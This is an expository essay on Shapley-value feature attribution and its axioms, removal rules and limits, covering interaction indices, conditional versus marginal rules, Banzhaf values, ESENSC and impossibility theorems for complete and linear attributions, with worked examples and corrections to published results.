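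Papers from 2026 still use different indices. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives formulas for the Shapley interaction index and its Banzhaf counterpart, neither of which is complete. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) extends its method to n-Shapley Values, which are complete. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. That fits the interaction indices well, although the complete ones agree whenever the model has no interactions larger than size k.

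### Recomputing the polynomial tests

Zhang and colleagues tested several methods by hand on three polynomials whose variables are 1 or −1. The first is ½x₁ − ⅓x₂ + ¼x₃. The second adds −⅕x₁x₂ + ⅙x₁x₃ − (1/7)x₂x₃, and the third also adds ⅛x₁x₂x₃. They set the order of each interaction index to the degree of the polynomial, while LIME and SHAP always gave additive formulas. The table shows how many of the eight inputs each formula got right, first for the formulas as printed and then for the formulas recomputed with −1 meaning "removed", as the paper defines it.

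| Method | Degree 1 | Degree 2, printed | Degree 2, recomputed | Degree 3, printed | Degree 3, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley interaction | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Faith-Shap | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmonica, without its penalty | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

SHAP gains an input because its formula must be exact for both the full and the empty set. The printed rows treat a removed feature as 0 when calculating the Shapley values but then apply the formula to inputs of −1, so it is no longer exact for the empty set.

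The Shapley-Taylor result for degree 3 is a more serious error. When n and k are both 3, the only set T available for the triple is the empty one, so every number in the index is a difference measured from the empty set. Adding these differences gives back the original outputs. For two features, for example,

v(1, 2) = v(∅) + [v(1) − v(∅)] + [v(2) − v(∅)] + [v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)].

The index must therefore be right for all eight inputs, and the paper's conclusion that Shapley-Taylor fails the third-degree test is wrong. One can reproduce the whole printed row by using the Shapley values 0.525, −0.463 and 0.304 for the single features instead of 0.5, −0.333 and 0.25, and then setting the triple to 0.176 instead of 0.125 to keep the total correct. The paper also prints the polynomial's true value for the input (−1, 1, −1) as +0.449, when it is −0.449.

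Zhang and colleagues say they are unsure whether Faith-Shap can in theory recover the exact coefficients of higher-order functions. It can if the function's degree is at most k, because a polynomial then fits the function exactly and the best fit is unique.

These tests mostly check whether a polynomial belongs to the class the method uses. The third polynomial is a more informative test of second-order methods, because no pairwise formula can reproduce x₁x₂x₃.

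| Second-order explanation | Inputs wrong | Size of each error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 1/3 | 0.204 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 | 1/6 | 0.144 |
| Truthful formula (equal weights) | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for five inputs and has the largest errors on the other three. The truthful formula has the smallest average error but isn't exact for any input, including the one being explained.

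### Choosing the terms after seeing the model

Fixing the degree can allow far more terms than a model needs. A model that outputs 1 only when ten features are all present lies outside G₉, and G₁₀ allows 1,024 terms, but the product of the ten features matches the model on every pattern. An analyst who has seen the model can add just that product to the additive functions and get a short, exact formula. Sparse-Fourier methods such as SPEX choose their terms this way.

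The Impossible Trinity doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the analyst fixes G before seeing the model. The resulting explanation is consistent and efficient, but "interpretable" no longer excludes anything, even a formula with all 1,024 terms.

The analyst can have some choice of terms without violating the premise if G is defined by a maximum number of terms instead of a specific list. Suppose G contains every polynomial with at most ten terms, of any degree. The analyst can then pick the terms after seeing the model, because G itself was fixed beforehand. The theorem still applies to any function that needs more than ten terms.

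Such a limit depends on the coding, however. The model that requires all ten features has one term when a removed feature is coded as 0, but 1,024 when it is coded as −1. For the parity of ten features, the counts are reversed. A limit on degree avoids this problem because G_k contains the same functions in either coding.

Choosing new terms for every patient also makes explanations harder to compare. If one patient's formula contains AC and the next patient's contains BD, the doctor has to work out whether the model treated them differently or the analyst picked different terms. A hospital could instead study last year's cases, ask its doctors which products they can reason about, and fix the list before the next patient arrives. Some new patients' set functions may then fall outside G, and the conflict would return for those patients.

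## Which axioms single out the Shapley value, and how the definition of removal changes them

The Shapley value is the only attribution for single features that satisfies the four Shapley axioms, but the axioms don't determine a unique index for interactions. The uniqueness proof also assumes that the set function v is given, and the axioms don't specify how to build v from a model. Under one common definition of removal, a feature that the model never uses can get a large attribution even when all four axioms hold.

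### The uniqueness proof

For a non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game u_T outputs 1 if every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. In the scaled game c·u_T, where c is any number, a feature outside T never changes the output, so the null-player axiom gives it zero. The features in T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Completeness requires the shares to add up to c, so each feature in T must get c/|T|.

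There is only one way to write a set function as a constant plus a weighted sum of unanimity games. Game theorists call the weight on u_T the Harsanyi dividend of T, written λ_T. It is the part of v(T) left over after subtracting v(none) and the dividends of all smaller sets inside T. For the insulin model, the dividends are the coefficients of the exact formula: 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 3 for C, and −1 each for AC and BC. The constant gives nobody anything, and linearity lets us add up the rest:

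φᵢ(v) = Σ λ_T / |T|, where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i.

Signal C gets 3 − ½ − ½ = 2, and A and B get 1.5 − ½ = 1 each. So at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms, and Shapley's formula satisfies them.

### Lundberg and Lee's version

Lundberg and Lee took their uniqueness theorem from a 1985 result by H. Peyton Young. Young kept completeness and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if none of its marginal contributions falls. A player that makes the same marginal contributions in two games must therefore get the same share in both, so its share depends only on its own contributions.

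That is enough to work out every share. In the insulin model, the terms 1.5B, 3C and −BC don't affect what A adds, so A's share is the same as in the smaller game 1.5A − AC. In that game, C's share depends only on −AC, which symmetry and completeness split equally between A and C, so C gets −½. The shares must add up to the game's total of ½, so A gets 1. The general proof also works up from games with few terms to games with many.

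Lundberg and Lee use local accuracy, monotonicity and a third property, missingness, under which a feature absent from the explained input gets zero. Symmetry is still needed, contrary to their claim that monotonicity makes it unnecessary, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The counterexample is a method that gives each feature what it adds in one fixed order of arrival. For the insulin signals in the order A, C, B, A gets 1.5, C gets 2 and B gets 0.5, which add up to 4. These shares also satisfy monotonicity, because each is a single marginal contribution and rises whenever all of that feature's contributions rise. But A and B get different amounts even though they are interchangeable, which violates symmetry.

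Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also found that symmetry can conflict with missingness and local accuracy if it covers missing features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, but the input being explained has only the first. Missingness requires the second feature to get zero, so symmetry would require the first to get zero too, but local accuracy requires it to get 1. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and monotonicity only to present features, and proves that only the Shapley value satisfies these restricted properties together with local accuracy and missingness. The paper also corrects the weights in the formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which can make the attributions add up to 1 when they should add up to 2.

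### The axioms apply to v, not to the model

The repaired theorem still assumes a fixed set function. Lundberg and Lee state theirs "for a given simplified input mapping", so it applies only after someone has chosen what removing a feature does. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because this choice can be made in many ways, the uniqueness result gives no meaningful reason to prefer one explanation of a model.

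*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which two features always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns the first feature and ignores the second. The table shows the Shapley values for the input (1, 1) under three removal rules.

| Removal rule | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Attributions |
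|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 0 |
| conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Under the conditional rule, keeping the second feature reveals that the first is also 1, so v(2) is 1. The two features are then interchangeable in v, and symmetry requires them to share the credit equally. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because the second feature changes v even though it doesn't change f.

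Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same thing in a linear model that predicted diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three of them, but the conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. This could mislead an auditor into thinking that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

The conditional rule can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y on data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The attribution of y works out to about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1), although raising y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 tells us that the 100x term adds 100 to the output.

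Computing the conditional averages directly from the training data also causes a practical problem. If nobody else in the data has exactly this patient's age, weight or blood pressure, then keeping any one of these features leaves only the patient to average over. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference from the overall average, and all features end up with the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating nearby values as equal, but the attributions then depended on how close the values had to be.

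Conditional attributions are linear as long as the set of features stays the same, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages. One of their objections is that conditional attributions can break linearity, but their example changes the set of features. It treats y² as a model with only the feature y, x as a model with only x, and y² + x as a model with both. If both features are included every time, each feature gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum, so the attributions add up.

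The marginal rule has a milder problem with symmetry. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p, and the second with probability q. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ whenever p ≠ q, even though f is symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature whose value is further from its average moves the output further from the output's average, which seems right to me.

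Sundararajan and Najmi's own solution is to state the axioms for f and use a fixed baseline. The four Shapley axioms, restated in this way, allow infinitely many methods when features are continuous, so they add two more. Changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, and if the model never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Only Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the whole set, apart from some technical conditions. (Their final statement leaves out completeness, but the theorem behind it includes it, and without it a method that gives every feature zero would also qualify.)

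If proportionality replaces the last of these requirements, Integrated Gradients becomes the unique method. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. For the model min(x₁, x₂) at the same input, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second feature. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their definition gives ½ each, because the output stays at zero until both features are present.

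### A conflict for every attribution method

The example with two identical features leads to a conflict that has nothing to do with Shapley values or with removal. Consider three requirements for an attribution method:

- A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero.
- Two models that agree on all real data get the same attributions on that data.
- Attributions are complete, so they add up to the output minus the average output.

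Let f = x₁ and f′ = x₂. Since the features are always equal, the two models agree on all real data. The first requirement makes the second feature's attribution zero for f and the first feature's attribution zero for f′. The second requirement makes the attributions at (1, 1) the same for both models, so both features get zero in both models. But the third requires the attributions to add up to the output minus its average, which is 1 − ½ = ½, so no method can meet all three requirements.

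The marginal rule violates the second requirement, since its attributions are (½, 0) for f and (0, ½) for f′, and the conditional rule violates the first. A method that satisfies both must violate completeness. One such method combines the conditional rule with the simplest summary, which removes one feature at a time from the full input. In both models, removing either feature loses no information, so both features get zero. An unused feature always gets zero under this method, because removing it while the others stay fixed can't change the average output.

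A similar problem arises when the two features are only near copies, as exact copies may be rare in real data. Suppose the features differ for one person in a million. The models' outputs then differ for that person, so the second requirement no longer applies and the contradiction disappears. But the first and third requirements still force attributions of (½, 0) for f and (0, ½) for f′ at (1, 1). The two models must therefore have completely different explanations for nearly everyone else, even though their outputs differ for only one person in a million. To avoid this, a method has to give some credit to unused features or give up completeness.

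### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the second requirement is reasonable depends on what the explanation is for. Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone types into the program. In the real world, a person's height and weight have common causes, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives. To find the effect of one input, one should set it by hand and leave the others as they normally are. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation,

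E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where the remaining features keep their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is the marginal rule. Lundberg and Lee had treated it as an approximation of the conditional rule, but on this argument the approximation was the correct definition all along, and efforts to estimate the conditional averages better were making SHAP worse.

Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions show causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Janzing and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making no claim about what would happen if the patient really lost weight. They need to know only that the program's inputs cause its output.

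The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "out-of-distribution" problem. In the example with identical features, changing the model to x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂) doesn't affect its output on real data, because the extra term is zero whenever the features are equal. But to calculate v(1), the marginal rule also runs the model on (1, 0), where the output is 5. The attributions at (1, 1) therefore change from ½ and 0 to 1.5 and −1. Replacing the 4 with a larger number can make them arbitrarily large in magnitude without changing any prediction on real data.

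The conditional rule avoids such inputs, at least if estimated well, and some people want the indirect influence it picks up. If a lender removes race from a model but keeps the postcode, which is correlated with race, the conditional rule can still give race a non-zero attribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a debate over whether this is an advantage or a paradox. As in Rudin's COMPAS example, such an attribution would not show that the model uses race.

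*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the application, because the marginal rule is true to the model and the conditional rule is true to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes one case that favours the conditional rule, a study of gene expression in patients with a type of blood cancer. The aim was to learn about the disease, and the conditional rule identified more of the variables that mattered.

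I think the marginal rule is better for auditing a program, because it describes what the program does. But a scientist who uses the model only to learn about the world has little reason to care which of two identical measurements the model takes as input. Both rules satisfy the Shapley axioms, so the axioms can't be used to choose between them.

### Irrelevant features with higher scores than relevant ones

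Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang criticise Shapley values even for independent features, where the marginal and conditional rules agree. They compare the values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were dropped.

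Their main example is a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one activity for every honours student, and for other students the number depends on their background and subject. Only honours status is therefore relevant for an honours student. But with suitable predictions for the other students, honours status gets a Shapley value of zero, while background and subject get non-zero values.

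A smaller example, with invented numbers, has the same effect. Suppose the four kinds of student are equally common.

| | From the city | From the country |
|---|---|---|
| Honours | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a student is an honours student from the city. The average prediction is 1.5 for all students, 1 for honours students, 0.5 for students from the city and 1 for students who are both. Learning first that she is an honours student lowers the prediction by 0.5, while learning it second raises the prediction by 0.5. These changes cancel, so her honours status gets an attribution of zero. Coming from the city gets −0.5, although it makes no difference to the prediction for any honours student.

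The problem also occurs in models with ordinary outputs. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all the non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, and more than 99% had at least one of the mismatches on their list. None had the most extreme mismatch, in which every relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) builds larger yes-or-no classifiers by adding a feature to a smaller one.

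A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something different, namely each feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average. The average includes students without honours, for whom living in the city matters a great deal. The axioms still hold, because the null-player axiom applies only to features that never affect v, and coming from the city does affect v. I find this convincing as a defence of the theorem but not of common practice. People read a score of zero as a sign that a feature didn't matter, but here the feature that scores zero is the only one that guarantees the prediction.

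Changing v can correct the ranking without changing Shapley's formula. One way is to replace each prediction with 1 if it equals this student's and 0 if it doesn't, before computing v. Her honours status then gets ½ and the city gets zero. This works here because the problem came from the sizes of the other predictions, but it doesn't help with a model that already outputs 1 or 0. For example, if a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is 1, and the input is (1, 0), the first feature is enough to guarantee the output, but the second still gets −⅛.

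A stricter correction sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. If adding an irrelevant feature to S produced a sufficient set, that set would contain a smallest sufficient set without the feature, so S would already have been sufficient. Irrelevant features are therefore null players and get zero attribution. Adding a relevant feature makes some set sufficient and never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so relevant features get more than zero. In the model with two features, the attributions become 1 and 0.

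However, these attributions add up to 1 whatever the model predicts, so they don't measure how much a feature raised or lowered the output. They also give a feature that leaves a prediction 99% certain no more credit than one that leaves it 50% certain, unless adding another feature guarantees the prediction. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can take a lot of computation, because the prediction must hold for every value of the other features.

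### Giving up completeness

Banzhaf values satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom but not completeness. Many other ways of weighting marginal contributions satisfy the same three axioms, but only Banzhaf values also meet the condition that when two features are merged into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, the merged feature gets the sum of their two values.

Requiring a merged feature to get the sum of the two original values leads to the Banzhaf value, as unanimity games show. Merging two features in a three-feature unanimity game produces a two-feature unanimity game, so each feature's share must halve each time the game grows by one feature. If a feature on its own gets its full contribution of 1, then each feature in a set of size t gets 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf value. Preserving the total under merging could be useful for images, where the division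 into patches is arbitrary. In a unanimity game with three patches, the Shapley values of two patches add up to ⅔, but merging them gives a patch with a value of ½. Their total Banzhaf value is ½ before and after merging.

The conflict over unused features also arises with Banzhaf values. Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same when there are only two features, so the conditional rule still gives ¼ to the copy that the model ignores.

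Completeness causes more trouble when the aim is to measure a feature's importance across a whole population. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) considers an outcome equal to β times one feature, which has a correlation of 0.6 with a second feature. If both features have a variance of 1 and importance means variance explained, the Shapley values are 0.82β² for the first feature and 0.18β² for the second, even though the outcome doesn't depend on the second.

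Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe three axioms that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed in 2024 to prevent this.

- Functional dependence: a feature has zero importance if and only if the expected outcome, given all the features, doesn't depend on it.
- Freedom from correlation: a feature's importance stays the same if one makes it independent of the other features while keeping everything else fixed.
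- Linear agreement: if the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the features, each feature's importance is the square of its weight.

In the example, these axioms give β² and zero. The axioms are incompatible with completeness. If the outcome is the sum of two unit-variance features with a correlation of 0.6, each feature has an importance of 1, so the importances sum to 2, but the variance to be explained is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2.

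Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to the second axiom. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area give largely the same information, so someone who wants to know what each measurement adds may want both to count for less. The researchers keep only one requirement, that a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Shapley values fail this requirement, as the example shows.

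They also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes identical features. Without that assumption, it wouldn't be clear whether the expected outcome depends on x₁ or x₂, since either formula describes the data. Their own requirement would give both features zero importance, as removing one feature at a time under the conditional rule did. This would happen even if the outcome were the value the two features share, although together they would determine it completely.

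### Giving up exact Shapley values for speed

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) change the axioms in *ESENSC* for a different reason. They wanted a rule that needs far fewer than 2ⁿ outputs. For each feature, they average what it adds to the empty input and what the full input loses without it. They then add the same correction to every feature for which at least one of these numbers is not zero, so that the attributions are complete. With 50 features, this takes 102 outputs.

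For the insulin model, C contributes 3 units on its own and 1 unit when added last, which averages 2. A and B average 1 each. These averages already sum to 4, so they need no correction and equal the Shapley values. The two methods always agree when a model has no interactions among three or more features.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule with five properties when there are at least four features. The first two are completeness and the null-player axiom. The third requires pairwise terms to be split equally when a model has only single-feature and pairwise terms. The fourth is a weakened condition on how the difference between two features' attributions may change from one model to another. Shapley values satisfy these four but not the fifth, which allows the attributions to depend on at most 2n + 2 entries of the table. The fifth property limits computation, and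 a reader of the explanation has no reason to want it for its own sake.

In tests on Californian house prices, ESENSC came close to the exact Shapley values for a neural network and for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and did better than several common approximations. Hiraki and colleagues measured running times with up to 512 features, but they could compute the exact values for comparison only with up to 16.

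However, the equal correction can produce strange results. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three features are all present, and a fourth feature adds 0.001 in every combination. The averages are ½ for each of the first three features and 0.001 for the fourth. They sum to 1.501, but the output is 1.001, so ESENSC subtracts 0.125 from each. The fourth feature gets −0.124, although it always raises the output. If it added nothing, it would get zero. Its Shapley value is 0.001, since by linearity its contribution can be attributed separately from that of the other three features, and by completeness it then receives all of that contribution.

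## What complete and linear attributions cannot tell about a model's behaviour

The Shapley axioms determine every attribution once someone has chosen a removal rule, but they don't determine what a user may conclude from those attributions. An applicant who sees a positive attribution for her credit rating will probably conclude that a slightly better rating would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, don't justify this conclusion. Their theorem concerns small changes to a feature that stays in place, unlike the Impossible Trinity, which concerns removed features.

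### Three models with the same attribution

Completeness has its usual meaning here. The baseline may be the training data, as in SHAP, or a single example, as in Integrated Gradients.

Linearity is narrower than Shapley's axiom. It applies only to models without interactions, which have the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and it requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear under the marginal rule. Integrated Gradients is always linear, and it is complete if the model is smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional rule to future work. That rule isn't linear in their sense when features are correlated, because it can credit a feature whose own term is zero.

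If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The attribution therefore doesn't depend on the model's slope at x.

Suppose a lender scores applications by credit rating alone. Ratings of 2, 6 and 10 are equally common in the baseline, and the applicant's rating is 6. The table gives the scores from three possible models, each linear between the ratings shown.

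| Model | Rating 2 | Rating 5 | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Rating 10 | Attribution at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising near 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| falling near 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| flat near 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

All three models give this applicant a score of 6, and each model's average score over the baseline is 5, so the attribution is 1 each time. A slightly better rating would help her under the first model, hurt her under the second and make no difference under the third.

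The attribution can also be negative when a better rating would help the applicant. Suppose the rising model stays the same above a rating of 5, but gives a score of 8 at rating 2 and falls in a straight line to a score of 5 at rating 5. The average is now 7 and the attribution is −1, although the model has not changed near her rating.

The general proof uses the same method. Changing the model's slope far from x changes the baseline average without changing the model's behaviour near x, so any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. In the lender's case, each unit of slope added between ratings 2 and 5 raises the attribution by one.

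Suppose the lender's data also includes income and age, but the rising and falling models don't use either. By linearity, the rating keeps its attribution from the one-feature model, and by completeness, income and age get zero. The two models then have identical lists of attributions, so comparing features can't distinguish the models either.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises near x, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the list of attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, so the user may also toss coins. They then define two measures of success:

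- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever such model gives the lowest probability.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst such model.

A user who ignores the attributions and always rejects with probability t has a specificity of 1 − t and a sensitivity of t. The theorem states that no test based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

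specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose one model satisfies the null hypothesis, another satisfies the alternative, and both have the same attributions. The rule receives the same input for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability t. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t.

The theorem's first of two assumptions is that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example outside it is enough. If the whole baseline lay inside the neighbourhood, the attribution would depend only on local behaviour and might well be informative.

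Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either way near x and consist of a few linear pieces further away. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, compute functions made of linear pieces, and large enough networks meet this assumption. Linear models don't meet it. In a linear model, SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a user can work out the sign of the weight unless the value equals the average.

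Bilodeau and colleagues add that the theorem still holds if the models have a maximum slope, but this is true only if the limit is large enough relative to the distance to the baseline. The three lending models never have a slope steeper than 1, so a limit of 1 still allows them. But if the baseline were the single rating 4.5, with the same limit, a model that rises by one point per rating point between 5 and 7 would get an attribution between 0.5 and 1.5, and one that falls at the same rate would get an attribution between −1.5 and −0.5. The sign of the attribution would then always show correctly whether the model rises or falls over that range.

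The failure in this theorem can occur at any input, in the neighbourhood the user wants to know about. In this respect the theorem is stronger than the earlier result of Han and colleagues, who showed that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fails in another.

The gradient, which gives each feature the model's slope at x, distinguishes the three lending models, with values of 1, −1 and 0. It is neither complete nor tied to a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods can't, however small the changes. Their statement about the gradient is slightly too strong, because it fixes one size of change for all models in advance, and a rich class always contains a model that is flat at x but bends within that distance. The result holds if "small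 enough" may depend on the model.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem needs only one misleading pair of models, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the one-feature models axⁿ − x, where the power n is fixed and at least 2. They draw a at random from a standard normal distribution and explain the input x = 1. They conclude that if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

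When n = 2 and a = 1, the model x² − x has a slope of 1 at x = 1, so raising x raises the output. If the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75, the average output is 0.75. The output at x = 1 is 0, so the attribution is −0.75 even though the slope is positive. The same thing happens for every a between 0.5 and 4, which contains about 31% of the normal distribution.

The proof leaves out a term and is valid only if the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the published statement. If the baseline is the single value 0.8, the average of X² is 0.64, which is within the stated range, but the signs differ for only about 2% of models. So even in this small class, the error rate depends heavily on the baseline.

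Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data, using five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the same 20 test examples.

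They found the correct answers by running the networks. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, in 20 evenly spaced steps, and recorded the outputs. From these they set two tasks:

- Recourse: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
- Spurious features: does changing the feature vary the output more than 80% of comparable changes do?

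They answered each question by comparing the attribution with a threshold, using its signed value for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Integrated Gradients did somewhat better with a baseline of each feature's minimum than with a baseline of zeros, but results with both baselines were often near chance. Three simpler methods did much better than chance on some tabular datasets: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME. But they failed on other tasks, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way of knowing in advance when they will work. On images, every method was near chance.

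The tabular results are stronger evidence against SHAP than the image results. On images, the features were ten randomly chosen pixels, and the software approximated SHAP by masking groups of pixels, so a poor result for a single pixel isn't surprising. The gradient also failed on images, which suggests that those tasks were hard for all the methods. The tasks also suited the simpler methods, which measure the model's behaviour only near the input. This was true even of LIME, because the experimenters fitted it to inputs with a little random noise added instead of removing features.

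### Running the model instead

An applicant who wants to know whether a rating of 6.5 would raise her score can have the lender run the model with 6.5. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this brute-force approach whenever the user can state the question exactly.

It can also take fewer runs of the network. To estimate the SHAP values of one tabular example, they sampled 500 sets of features and 100 baseline examples, which comes to about 50,000 runs if every set is paired with every example. They got correct answers with 20 runs per feature, or about 200 for an example with ten features.

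They also prove a guarantee for finding out whether a feature matters at all. Suppose the user varies one feature over a range of length δ and wants to detect any change in the output of at least ε. Suppose too that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. If the output changes by ε at some value, it must still differ from its original level at all values less than ε/L away. A run at a random value therefore has a good chance of detecting the change. According to the theorem, n random runs detect it with probability

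sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The specificity is 1, because the user reports an effect only after seeing one.

The formula overstates the chance of detection if the change occurs at the end of the range, because half of the interval around it lies outside the range. The guaranteed chance per run is then ε/(Lδ), half the published figure. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change with a probability of at least 67%, rather than the published formula's 92%.

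The difference grows with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might carry a watermark, vary them all together, and estimate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90%. With the corrected figure, the chance of detection per run falls from 0.4¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million runs. Evenly spaced values need far fewer runs than random ones. With three per pixel, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a tested value, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs are certain to detect the change.

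All of these guarantees require a value for L, the limit on how steep the network can be, and few people know that limit for their own network. If the true limit is higher than the assumed one, a narrow spike can go undetected. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of features, so brute force suits questions about one or two features better than a search through a whole image.

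### Is local change the right question?

One can object that the theorem's standard is too strict, since it defines specificity and sensitivity as worst cases over all models in a rich class. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistics uses the same standard, where a test with a 5% false positive rate must keep to that rate for every distribution the null hypothesis allows. They also point out that uncountably many pairs of models are misleading. But an uncountable set can still be extremely rare among the networks that training produces. A bank that audits its own network wants to know how often attributions mislead for networks like that one, which the experiments address but the theorem doesn't.

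A stronger reply in defence of SHAP is that the attribution of 1 was correct for all three lending models, because the applicant scored one point above the average each time. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) make a related distinction between local attribution, where a feature matters if changing it would greatly affect the output, and global attribution, where it matters if it accounts for a large part of the output's value. They observe that the two almost always pick out entirely different features in practical networks. Sarpong and Commey draw the general conclusion from such cases that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

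This defence of the method doesn't extend to everyone who uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who calculated Shapley values for the rules that determine which patients a trial may admit. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule's effects in different settings could cancel out, as they did for the honours student.

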